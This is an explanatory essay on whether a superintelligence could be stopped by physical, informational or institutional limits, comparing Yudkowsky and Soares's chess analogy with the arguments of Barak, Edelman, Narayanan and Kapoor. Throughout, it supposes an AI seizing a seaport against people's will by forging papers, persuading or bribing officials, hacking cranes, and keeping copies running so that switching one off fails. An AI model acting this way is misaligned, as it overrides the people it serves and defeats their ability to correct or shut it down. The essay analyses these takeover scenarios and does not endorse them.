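# Whether superintelligence can be constrained by physical or institutional limits, and what strategic games tell us about real conflict

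## What the dispute is about

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree, often sharply, about what such a system could do to people who opposed it. Some expect it to defeat them as reliably as a chess program beats a human champion. Others expect physics, the unpredictability of events, the slowness of experiments and the rules of human society to limit it, much as they limit clever people now.

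The disagreement has practical consequences. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would win any contest has a strong reason to oppose building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. They conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that society can worry less about how fast capabilities grow and should focus more on how people deploy them.

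The dispute is about what, if anything, could stop an AI far more intelligent than people from getting something they were determined to refuse it. For example, the AI might want control of a large seaport that the port authority, the government and the courts all meant to keep in human hands.

"Wanted" here means that the AI acts consistently and competently to bring an outcome about, whatever it does or doesn't feel. Whether an AI would ever pursue something against people's will is a separate question, and one can take a view on the port without answering it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument in that philosopher's 2014 book, has one premise about means, that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control, including humans. Another premise, about ends, is that how able a system is does not determine what it pursues. *More on Intelligence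 as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates the second premise with two generals on opposite sides of a war, who may be equally skilled and want opposite things. The dispute over limits is only about means.

### How high the bar is

Bostrom's definition is the common starting point. As AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes it, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", and does so "in virtually all domains of interest". The requirement to excel in virtually all domains rules out a chess program, which exceeds everyone at only one thing. The definition doesn't specify whether the machine has to outperform an average person, the best expert alive, or a whole profession working together.

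*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that size is roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, and no machine would ever count as better than they are. Such a superintelligence may also consist of millions of copies of one system working in parallel.

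Under the stricter definition, a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the port authority could not rely on its staff to outthink one, even if they could outthink any individual person. The authority would still have its other assets, such as the cranes, the legal title to the land, the guards at the gate and people's habit of doing what the harbourmaster tells them.

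No system in late 2026 meets this bar, but the question is no longer remote. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI did in 2026. It constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. It generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. It ported Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more. Genewein and colleagues still see clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows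 about tenfold a year. Hardware improves 1.5 times, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to a little over 11.

### Intelligence, knowledge, capability and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by this definition, the most intelligent people in the world must be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point, since he had in effect defined intelligence as power. Defining superintelligence the same way assumes an answer to the question of whether physical or institutional limits can constrain it.

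For example, a senior surgeon visiting her mother in hospital, in a town where she has never worked, is as intelligent as she was at home. She hasn't seen her mother's scan, so she lacks knowledge that even the most junior doctor on the ward has. She could repair the fault, but only with the scan, an operating theatre and permission to use it. Her capability, meaning what she can do, depends on the information, tools and permissions she has. The junior doctor has the power on the ward because the hospital appointed him, so the nurses will give the drug he orders and ignore the one she recommends.

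Power is the ability to change what happens in the world, and it depends on resources, access and authority as well as on capability. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. An AI might use either to gain control of the port. It might get the port authority to cooperate through persuasion, payment or threats, or it might find a way to run the cranes and ships without needing the authority's consent.

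Bostrom and Patel disagree about how far intelligence leads to power. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates the book of the same name, argues that it leads very far, because humanity dominates the Earth through its brains and owes little to its muscles or teeth. Patel gives examples that suggest otherwise. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, and the most powerful people alive are not the best physicists. Patel thinks they are powerful because they hold authority that a great many others trust and obey.

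The two arguments are compatible, because Bostrom compares species while Patel compares individuals within one. Patel makes a similar distinction when he notes that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, with its many Trevithicks, built a global empire. Much therefore depends on which comparison fits AI. A single system that depends on people for its electricity and legal standing looks rather like Trevithick, while millions of copies that share whatever any one of them learns look more like Britain. Patel expects something like the second case, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else through ordinary commerce. His forecast doesn't involve a scheming mastermind, but it still gives little reason to think that an institution like the port authority could constrain AI.

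### Headroom

Even where intelligence improves results, there may be little left to gain. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that headroom can be small for two opposite reasons.

Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, and a superintelligence playing a careful ten-year-old would draw too, however intelligent it was. Other tasks are so hard that nobody can do them well, which Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling. Their main example is predicting the weather. Forecasts for the next few days are good and have steadily improved, but after about ten days, they report, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on local historical records, because small errors in the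 starting measurements grow exponentially. A superintelligence could therefore do little better than an almanac at predicting whether it will rain on the port on a given afternoon next month. It could still do better than people at predicting statistics, such as the number of storms in a season.

Chess lies between tic-tac-toe and forecasting next month's weather. It is hard enough that human champions play it imperfectly, and tractable enough that a machine can play it far better. Much of the argument about superintelligence is about whether war, politics, business and persuasion leave as much room to outperform humans as chess does, or as little as the other two.

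A task's headroom, or room for better performance, is defined for a fixed set of rules, which limits what one can conclude from it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will steer the game to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". Chess has a great deal of headroom, but a human who turns Stockfish off is no longer playing chess, and Stockfish cannot respond. A machine that can act outside the game can also get around the rules. An AI that badly needed to win at tic-tac-toe, and could only draw by playing normally, might distract its opponent or tamper with the scoring. A low ceiling on forecasting also gives less protection than it first appears to, since a port manager who cannot predict a storm can still build a higher sea wall.

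### Four kinds of limit

What might stop an AI from taking the port falls under four heads, and intelligence bears on each of them differently.

Logical and computational limits apply to any reasoner. Some questions have no general method of solution, and others have answers that would take any computer too long to find, as is probably true of the best plan for loading thousands of containers onto dozens of ships. More intelligence does not remove such a limit, but it often makes the limit irrelevant, since a port can run well on a plan slightly worse than the best. In their table of limits on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues make the general point that results about computational hardness often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods do well in practice with far less computation.

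Physical limits concern matter, energy and time. No signal travels faster than light, a crane needs energy for every lift, and a loaded ship takes weeks to cross an ocean, regardless of its owner's intelligence. A superintelligence would have to work within the laws of physics, but it might design much faster ships and cranes. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* argues that present technology is probably nowhere near the best that physics permits, partly because evolution produced living things without foresight and from a narrow range of materials, so engineers could in principle improve on anything an organism does. It is therefore hard to derive particular limits from the general one. Genewein and colleagues concede that their own table does not easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

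Informational limits come from what an agent has not observed. Even a very intelligent agent cannot work out what is in a sealed container if nothing outside it depends on the contents. If there is some trace, a better reasoner can infer more from the container's weight, its route and the shipper's past declarations, and can choose better which containers to open. A modest reasoner with an X-ray scanner may still do better than a brilliant one without it, so access matters here at least as much as intelligence. The future is a harder case because no scanner can observe it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites writers who regard limits on predictability as limits on intelligence itself. One of them, Lawrence, holds that there is normally a time beyond which things become "too misty to compute".

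Institutional limits come from other people. An institution is a lasting system of rules and offices, such as a court, market, firm or army, that constrains and enables those who act within it. To run the port, an AI would have to deal with its owner, customs service, insurers, trade union and police force. Reasoning alone could not make the AI the lawful owner, because owning the port means being accepted as its owner by courts, banks and officials. But no law of nature fixes what they accept. An AI might persuade the officials, buy the port, find a gap in the law, forge the papers or work through a person who already holds office.

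This last kind of limit is the most open to dispute, and writers on superintelligence give it different weight. Genewein and colleagues leave legal and regulatory constraints outside their scope. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their argument on limits external to AI systems, which an AI could not overcome merely by improving its own design. They add that many of these limits *should* be external. Their claim is therefore partly a description and partly a recommendation, and the recommended limits offer no protection until people put them in place.

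These limits stop an AI only if every route to its goal runs into at least one of them. A superintelligence that could not foresee the harbourmaster's decisions would be unable to use any plan that depends on foreseeing them, but it could still make a generous offer for the port. Anyone who argues from a single limit therefore also needs to show that the remaining routes are blocked. Those who argue from superior intelligence need to examine each step of a route they claim is open, since one that looks open in outline may include a step that takes ten years or needs someone's signature.

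### The three positions

The main parties disagree about how much a superintelligence could do within the laws of physics, and about whether people could hold on to what they had decided to keep. None of them thinks that a superintelligence could break those laws.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, argue that a superintelligence would reach whatever outcome it steered towards, and that people can be confident of this without foreseeing its moves, as they can with the chess program Stockfish. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in different ways, that brilliant strategy is less decisive in the real world than in chess, so people and their institutions can stay in charge of very capable machines. An intermediate view is that the limits are real and would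 slow a superintelligence, but lie so far above human ability that they wouldn't stop it.

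## The case that a much smarter mind wins

Anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an ordinary club player at chess, even though nobody can predict his tenth move. Carlsen is a former world champion, and chess programs rate him the strongest human player in history. Yudkowsky and Soares start from this example in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

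People who hear that a superintelligence could defeat humanity usually ask how. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky answers that he can't say exactly, just as he can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish. If he could predict them, he could play as well as it does. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, has compared humanity to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As the pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

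The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how an amateur playing chess against Carlsen can reasonably be sure of losing while unsure of every move, even though the result follows exactly from the moves. The amateur knows all the rules but not most of what follows from them, and Carlsen knows more of it. A surprising move from Carlsen shows that the amateur had missed something in the position, so his chances are probably worse than he thought.

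Failing to imagine how one would lose is poor evidence that one wouldn't, and the evidence is weaker when one can check only a small share of the possibilities. A tic-tac-toe player can check every line of play, and if none of them loses, he is safe. An amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can check only a tiny fraction of the lines, and a port authority that has listed twenty ways it might lose control of its port has checked an even smaller fraction of the possibilities.

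But this doesn't show that a winning line exists. Confidence in Carlsen comes from his record of many games against many people. No superintelligence has a record of beating governments, so the argument needs a more general account of what a large advantage in skill does for whoever has it.

### Relative efficiency

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their example from the stock market. Suppose someone's uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoyed playing Super Mario Bros. and expects the company to do well. The people selling to him have also heard of Super Mario, and they would rather have the $14.81. If nobody in finance had known about the game and the shares had stood at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would have rushed to buy, pushing the price up. Trading on a piece of knowledge uses up the profit in it, and by the time the uncle buys, other traders have almost always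 traded on anything he knows.

The price can still be wrong, but the uncle can't tell in which direction. Economists call this idea the efficient market hypothesis, a name that Yudkowsky and Soares dislike because it suggests that markets are wise or just. They would have preferred the "inexploitable prices hypothesis", since the claim is only that certain prices are hard to exploit.

They generalise the idea to any two agents and call it relative efficiency. It has one form for beliefs and another for actions:

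- Alice is *epistemically efficient* relative to Bob, within some domain, if her probabilities may be imperfect but Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she is mistaken. For a numerical estimate this means that Bob's best guess at her error, given everything he knows, is zero.
- Alice is *instrumentally efficient* relative to Bob, within some domain, if she may be imperfect at pursuing her goals but Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she is failing.

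Neither form requires perfection, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. They imagine aliens, thousands of years ahead of humanity in science, estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens will get the number wrong, but it would be silly to expect them to guess ten per cent low because they forgot how light hydrogen is, since any correction that occurs to us will have occurred to them.

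Instrumental efficiency also depends on the observer. An opponent is efficient relative to you when a move of theirs looks bad and you respond by doubting your own analysis. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly everyone, but he makes losing moves against Stockfish, which can find better ones. The gap in skill has to be wide, because an opponent who is only moderately better than you will usually win but will sometimes make blunders you can see.

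Even in the market the property has exceptions. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions Warren Buffett, whose 2011 bet on a struggling Bank of America earned him twelve billion dollars within six years. Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's friends made money by seeing earlier than other traders how the COVID lockdowns would affect prices. So a weaker party may occasionally find a mistake, but it can't count on finding one.

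Relative efficiency rules out the familiar kind of plan in which people win because the machine overlooks something they can see. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, whether Ultron had better options, and it listed several, including an engineered virus. If the port authority plans to stop an AI by cutting the power to its servers, the authority should assume that the AI has anticipated this.

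### The step from chess to the world

Thinking of the switch is not the same as having an answer to it, however. Written out as premises, the argument has a step that the chess example makes easy to miss:

1. Machines can become far better than people at predicting events and choosing actions, in virtually every domain.
2. A large enough advantage makes a machine efficient relative to people, so they can't rely on finding its mistakes.
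3. The machine is trying to bring about something that people are determined to prevent.
4. The world offers a smarter player enough winning moves from wherever it starts. That is, some courses of action open to the machine lead to its goal whatever people do in response.
5. A machine that skilled will find one of them.
6. So the machine gets what it is after, although nobody can say beforehand how.

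Premise 4 extends the argument from chess to the world. Relative efficiency isn't enough to do this, because an efficient player can still lose. If Stockfish has only a king against a king and queen, anyone who has learnt the basic checkmate will beat it. Stockfish will lose without making any mistake its opponent could identify, because it has no winning moves. An ordinary game gives both sides the same pieces, but the result can change when the sides are unequal. The amateur titotal won nine games out of ten against a Stockfish that started without its queen. Similarly, an AI that wanted the port might start with no cranes, guards or legal standing.

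Those who accept premise 4 think that the world offers so many more options than a chessboard that a sufficiently good player will find a way to win from almost any starting position. Chess players know all the rules of their game, but people are still discovering what matter, biology and other people can do, so there are moves nobody has thought of because they depend on facts nobody knows. Even titotal, who rejects Miles's conclusion, grants that secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and the possibility of betrayal all favour the more intelligent side.

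Miles defended the same view in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira (Shapira, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, 2025). Shapira raised the objection that people have already made the easy advances, so a smarter system would gain little. "This argument works very well in 1200," Miles replied. He also pointed out that a physical system can do far more than one person, since a large group of people is such a system. The Apollo programme did what no five people could have done, and one could imagine the same programme staffed entirely by people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

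The Apollo programme is good evidence of headroom, but weaker evidence for premise 4, because it also had a government's money and many willing workers. Premise 4 requires that a machine be able to win without such resources, or to acquire them against opposition. Cases in which a small group with slightly better technology and planning overcame a large one, as the Spanish conquistadors did, are closer to what the premise requires.

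Another doubt is whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Noahpinion, an economics blog, reported on this hypothesis in 2026 and named the AI researcher François Chollet among those advancing it. The parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of the idea. In it, Mr Humman reasons that the most important chess lessons come first, so a rival who has played three times as many games may be only ten per cent better at forking two pieces with a knight. He refuses when a young lady invites him to bet that he can beat this rival.

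Mr Humman is right about the lessons but draws the wrong conclusion from them, because small advantages accumulate over a game. Suppose one player makes a losing mistake on one move in fifty, and another on one move in five hundred. Both will almost certainly avoid a losing mistake on any given move, but over forty moves the weaker player has about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one and the stronger about 92 per cent. The effect requires a contest with many moves, in which the opponent punishes each mistake. If a single committee vote decided the fate of the port, a small edge in skill would give only a small advantage.

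### Speed and copies

Premise 1 could hold even if machines had no deeper insight than people, because they might think faster. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that existing hardware would allow a machine to think 10,000 times as fast as a human. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, and they assume a neuron can fire at most a hundred times a second, so the ratio is at least ten million. They then assume that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. At that rate a machine would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

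Yudkowsky and Soares regard the allowance of a thousand operations as generous. It would cover a spike whose strength changed at each of a thousand points along its route, with every change depending on the last. It doesn't cover the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Scientists haven't agreed on a figure for that, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it required well over a thousand steps in series. They mean their number to illustrate what physics permits. It counts only the steps that must happen one after another, so it leaves open how many chips the machine would need, how much electricity it would use and how long it would spend moving data.

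A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would not get results 10,000 times sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, with the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. In a conflict, though, what matters is how much thinking each side can do before the other acts. If the port authority's board breaks for an hour's lunch, a machine running at this speed has more than a year to prepare for the afternoon session, but it still can't make a ship arrive any earlier.

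Copying multiplies a machine's abilities. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, and the expertise dies with its owner. An expert program can run without sleep on as many machines as are available, and each copy can pass on what it has learnt. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a civilisation of copies of von Neumann, Marie Curie, Steve Jobs and some of the world's best programmers and workers, all running at 10,000 times human speed. The copies would need computers and electricity, which people control at the start, and copies of one mind would tend to share its blind spots. Still, an opponent would gain little by outwitting or switching off one copy if the others carried on.

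### Humans, chimpanzees and culture

People who argue that better thinking brings power, as distinct from faster or more plentiful thinking, most often cite the gap between humans and other apes. Shapira told Miles that the human genome has diverged only slightly from those of our nearest relatives, and that nobody could tell from reading it that humans rule the other species. Yet chimpanzees now live only where people let them. If such a small biological difference produced such a large difference in power, a larger difference between machines and humans might produce an even larger one.

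*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, argues instead that humans dominate because they copy one another and so accumulate knowledge over generations. It describes the difference in individual intelligence between a human and a chimpanzee as "small to none". Hardly anyone would work out how to count to a hundred in their lifetime without being taught. Generations of Romans, no less intelligent than people today, struggled with Roman numerals without inventing a better system. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit built igloos, hunted and dressed. On this account, a brilliant mind with ordinary knowledge is not especially powerful, so a machine gains much less from greater intelligence than the comparison with chimpanzees implies.

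The essay applies the same reasoning to chess. According to the essay, one can predict a win for AlphaZero, a program that learnt by playing against itself, without predicting its moves, because it had practised on an enormous number of games. Taking over the world has no practice games, the essay argues, so a machine would have to learn from failed attempts that people would notice.

The essay's own account of evolution partly answers this. It attributes humans' ability to accumulate arithmetic, which chimpanzees don't do despite living alongside one another, to larger brains and an instinct to imitate. The ability to absorb a culture is therefore a property of brains, and a modest change in that ability made an immense difference. Machines are also well placed to benefit from culture, because they learn from a large share of what humanity has written, and copies that pool their experience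 would accumulate knowledge faster than any human society.

Miles also argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilisation. Culture changes far faster than genes do, so a species that became just intelligent enough to build one would have done so long before evolution could make it much cleverer. Miles allows for a delay of some hundreds of thousands of years, which is short by evolution's standards.

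If he is right, the human level is not a natural ceiling, and the importance of culture is no reason to think it is. The objection about practice still holds. A machine could inherit everything people have recorded about war, fraud and politics and still have no record of what happens when an AI tries to seize a port. We can't tell from the comparison with chimpanzees whether it could work that out from related cases or would have to fail a few times first.

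### The threshold for "magic"

Sceptics often say that intelligence is not magic. A short 2025 essay, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, agrees that no mind can override the laws of physics, but argues that people dismiss as magic many things that other people can already do. Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for working out where photographs were taken, correctly identified a photograph of nothing but blue sky as taken in Indonesia. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone. Someone who had never heard of Voss might have said that no AI could get hostile people to cooperate in a single conversation.

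Readers of the essay objected that these are practised skills in narrow fields. Rainbolt credits deliberate practice, the video of his feats shows only his best guesses, and dozens of people play the game better than he does. Voss may only have persuaded robbers to do what was already in their interest, since they were surrounded by police who wouldn't let them escape in exchange for hostages. Another reader answered that a machine could have all such skills at once, whereas a person has one or two.

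The examples show that bystanders are unreliable judges of what is impossible, so sounding like magic isn't enough reason to rule out a plan. But they don't show that intelligence alone would produce the skill. A machine can get the practice it needs where practice is easy to come by. One reader noted that programs trained on Rainbolt's game had been far better at it than he is for years, and those programs could learn from any number of photographs whose locations were already known. A machine that had to persuade one particular harbourmaster to give up the port could study other conversations, but it might get only one attempt at persuading him.

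## The case that most of the world is not like chess

An amateur who plays Stockfish has to play alone, because the rules of chess forbid him to consult another engine. A port authority defending its port would face no such rule and could use the best AI it could get. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman based their 2022 essay on this difference. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI will one day far outperform everyone now alive in many fields, but they doubt that it would defeat people who had very good AI of their own.

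### Long-term and short-term AI

Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. They say an AI has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it has done. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a working program or a won game of chess. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to maximise a country's output over a generation. Taking over the world is a long-term goal, since it might involve setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

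They argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They spend most of their essay arguing against the second hypothesis. If it is false, people can build AIs that match the long-term system at engineering and hacking but have no plans of their own for the port. The long-term AI would then have to overpower people who have these tools, which is harder than overpowering people today. For example, short-term AIs might help people write far more software with formally verified security, meaning a mathematical proof that the software meets its security specification. An AI trying to hack the port's cranes might then find no flaw to exploit.

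Barak and Edelman allow that the long-term AI could use short-term AIs too. Both sides would then have similar engineers, and the AI's remaining advantage would be in strategy. Barak and Edelman expect this advantage to be small, because skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They think economies are like the weather, where sophisticated models outperform simple ones by less as the forecast reaches further ahead. They cite advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to skip questions that a rule of thumb can settle and those that no model can answer, because extra effort helps only with the questions in between. They also point to Swedish army tests, on which politicians and heads of companies scored lower than doctors.

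One reader replied that an AI needs a large advantage in only one field, so showing that its advantage is usually small isn't enough. In Barak and Edelman's argument, the defenders would also have strong AI in that field, which helps if defence there is about as easy as attack. But the port authority has to protect every crane, gate and bank account, while an attacker can choose the weakest. Verified software would help protect the cranes, but there is no known equivalent for staff.

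### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI throughout. If an adviser in the first firm recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the chief executive can understand the reason, decide for herself and check later whether the firm's share has grown.

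An AI chief executive can choose strategies that have no short explanation. In chess, an engine may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible reply, to every reply after that, and so on. The only full justification is an enormous tree of moves, and the sacrifice works only if the player follows the plan to the end. A company's directors would have to follow such a strategy without understanding why it should work.

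Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. A plan with thousands of branches loses most of its value when events keep happening that no branch covers. They also argue that it is easier to check an answer than to find one. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks now learn it. If an AI found an excellent strategy and people could follow the reasoning, an adviser could explain it, and the human-led firm would lose nothing. So the AI-led firm gains only from strategies that are both excellent and impossible to explain, which Barak and Edelman think are rare.

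They also find it unlikely that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive blindly. But people may still give AI a good deal of control without being forced to. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Many did so without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. In another survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group argues that the boldest users affect the speed of adoption more than cautious institutions do.

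Taking advice isn't the same as giving up control, and those doctors still signed the prescriptions, but control can weaken over time. Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree with Barak and Edelman, concede that a person who has to approve every decision an AI makes usually ends up approving them without scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. A chief executive who has followed her AI adviser's last five hundred recommendations still has the right to refuse the next one, but she may no longer have an independent way of judging it.

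### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman also had a technical reason for expecting AI to be weaker at long-term goals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. If the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *H*. When *p* is one per cent, the system succeeds 37 per cent of the time on a hundred-step task but only about once in 23,000 attempts on a thousand-step task, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. The chess program AlphaZero avoided this problem partly because it could return to an earlier position in a game and try something else.

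In 2022, as Barak and Edelman noted, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. But companies now use it to train models on mathematics and programming, and AI agents complete tasks with very long chains of steps, such as rewriting Bun in another programming language. The arithmetic was right, but it assumes that an agent can't recover from a dead end. An agent whose code fails a test can undo the change and try again, much as AlphaZero could, but an agent that offends the harbourmaster can't undo the offence.

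These successes weaken Barak and Edelman's main claim less. Porting a program is a short-term goal by their definition, however long it takes, because anyone can run the tests at the end. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They asked frontier agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This fits Barak and Edelman's view quite well, provided that what matters is how easily people can check the work, not how many days it takes.

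Checkability doesn't neatly separate engineers from leaders, though. Another of Barak and Edelman's readers pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Nobody could tell whether it would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Good software engineers also plan years ahead, while many companies plan only for the next quarter and many politicians only for the next election. An AI that learnt to run long research programmes would have much of the skill that Barak and Edelman associate with leaders.

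Their defence also depends on short-term AIs having no long-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks will not produce such goals unless the goals help with the tasks. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict one word (or part of a word) at a time. If it had been trying to make its whole output as predictable as possible, it could have repeated "blah", which becomes easy to predict after ten or so repetitions. It didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately. The example fits today's agents less well. When a company rewards an agent for finishing a job of several thousand steps, the agent learns to accept early losses for the sake of the result. Such an agent is still far from having long-term goals, but the line between the two kinds of AI is harder to draw than it was in 2022.

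### Why people fall short of perfection

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by asking what holds people back at a task. Their essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be enormous but will take decades to arrive. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan lists three limits on human ability, with an example of each:

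- Computation limits people at chess. They can't examine enough positions, so a machine that examines more will beat them.
- Writing has intrinsic limits. Past a certain standard, there may be no better version of a letter for a cleverer writer to find.
- Missing knowledge limits people in medical research. Nobody can deduce which of two new drugs is safer if the answer depends on facts about the body that nobody has observed.

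The slide concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess". A machine's speed and memory remove only the first limit, so Narayanan doesn't expect a gap between machines and people in most work like the one between Stockfish and a grandmaster.

It is hard to know in advance which limit applies. Working out a protein's folded shape used to require slow laboratory work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that accuracy at predicting these shapes had stalled at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, reached about 90. AlphaFold learnt from structures that laboratories had already published. People already had much of the knowledge they needed but couldn't extract it, and it would have been natural to assume that the knowledge was missing. Other parts of medicine may turn out the same way, but some won't, because no existing record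 contains the side effects of a drug unlike any that people have taken.

### Capability, power and the proper opponent

Narayanan and Kapoor also think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to argue about. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project replies that size has the same problem, yet some comparisons of size are still clear. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is.

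Narayanan and Kapoor use the concepts of capability and power instead of intelligence, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power over their environment, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They expect power to stay mainly with people and organisations, who will use AI as they use other tools, and they think controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

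Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny that AI outsmarts people with AI help in any useful sense. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. In chess, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone during the 1990s and 2000s. Engines are now so strong that the human would add nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

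But for defence, the person doesn't need any skill. An amateur who copies all his moves from Stockfish will be evenly matched against another copy of Stockfish. Similarly, the port authority could be much less intelligent than the AI it faces and still keep the port, if it had an AI about as good and started with the cranes, the guards and the legal title. This seems to me the most important idea on the sceptical side, but it has two weak points. The attacker may be a new system well ahead of anything the authority can get, or the authority's AI may be a copy of the attacker and so work for it.

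### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor have turned their view into a prediction that events could refute. Some error is unavoidable in tasks where the outcome is partly random, and they think people are already close to the minimum error in many of the areas that worry others most. They predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

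The prediction compares AI with trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI that forecasts better than the average member of the public therefore doesn't refute it. Neither does an AI that wins debates, unless it also gets people to do things that harm them.

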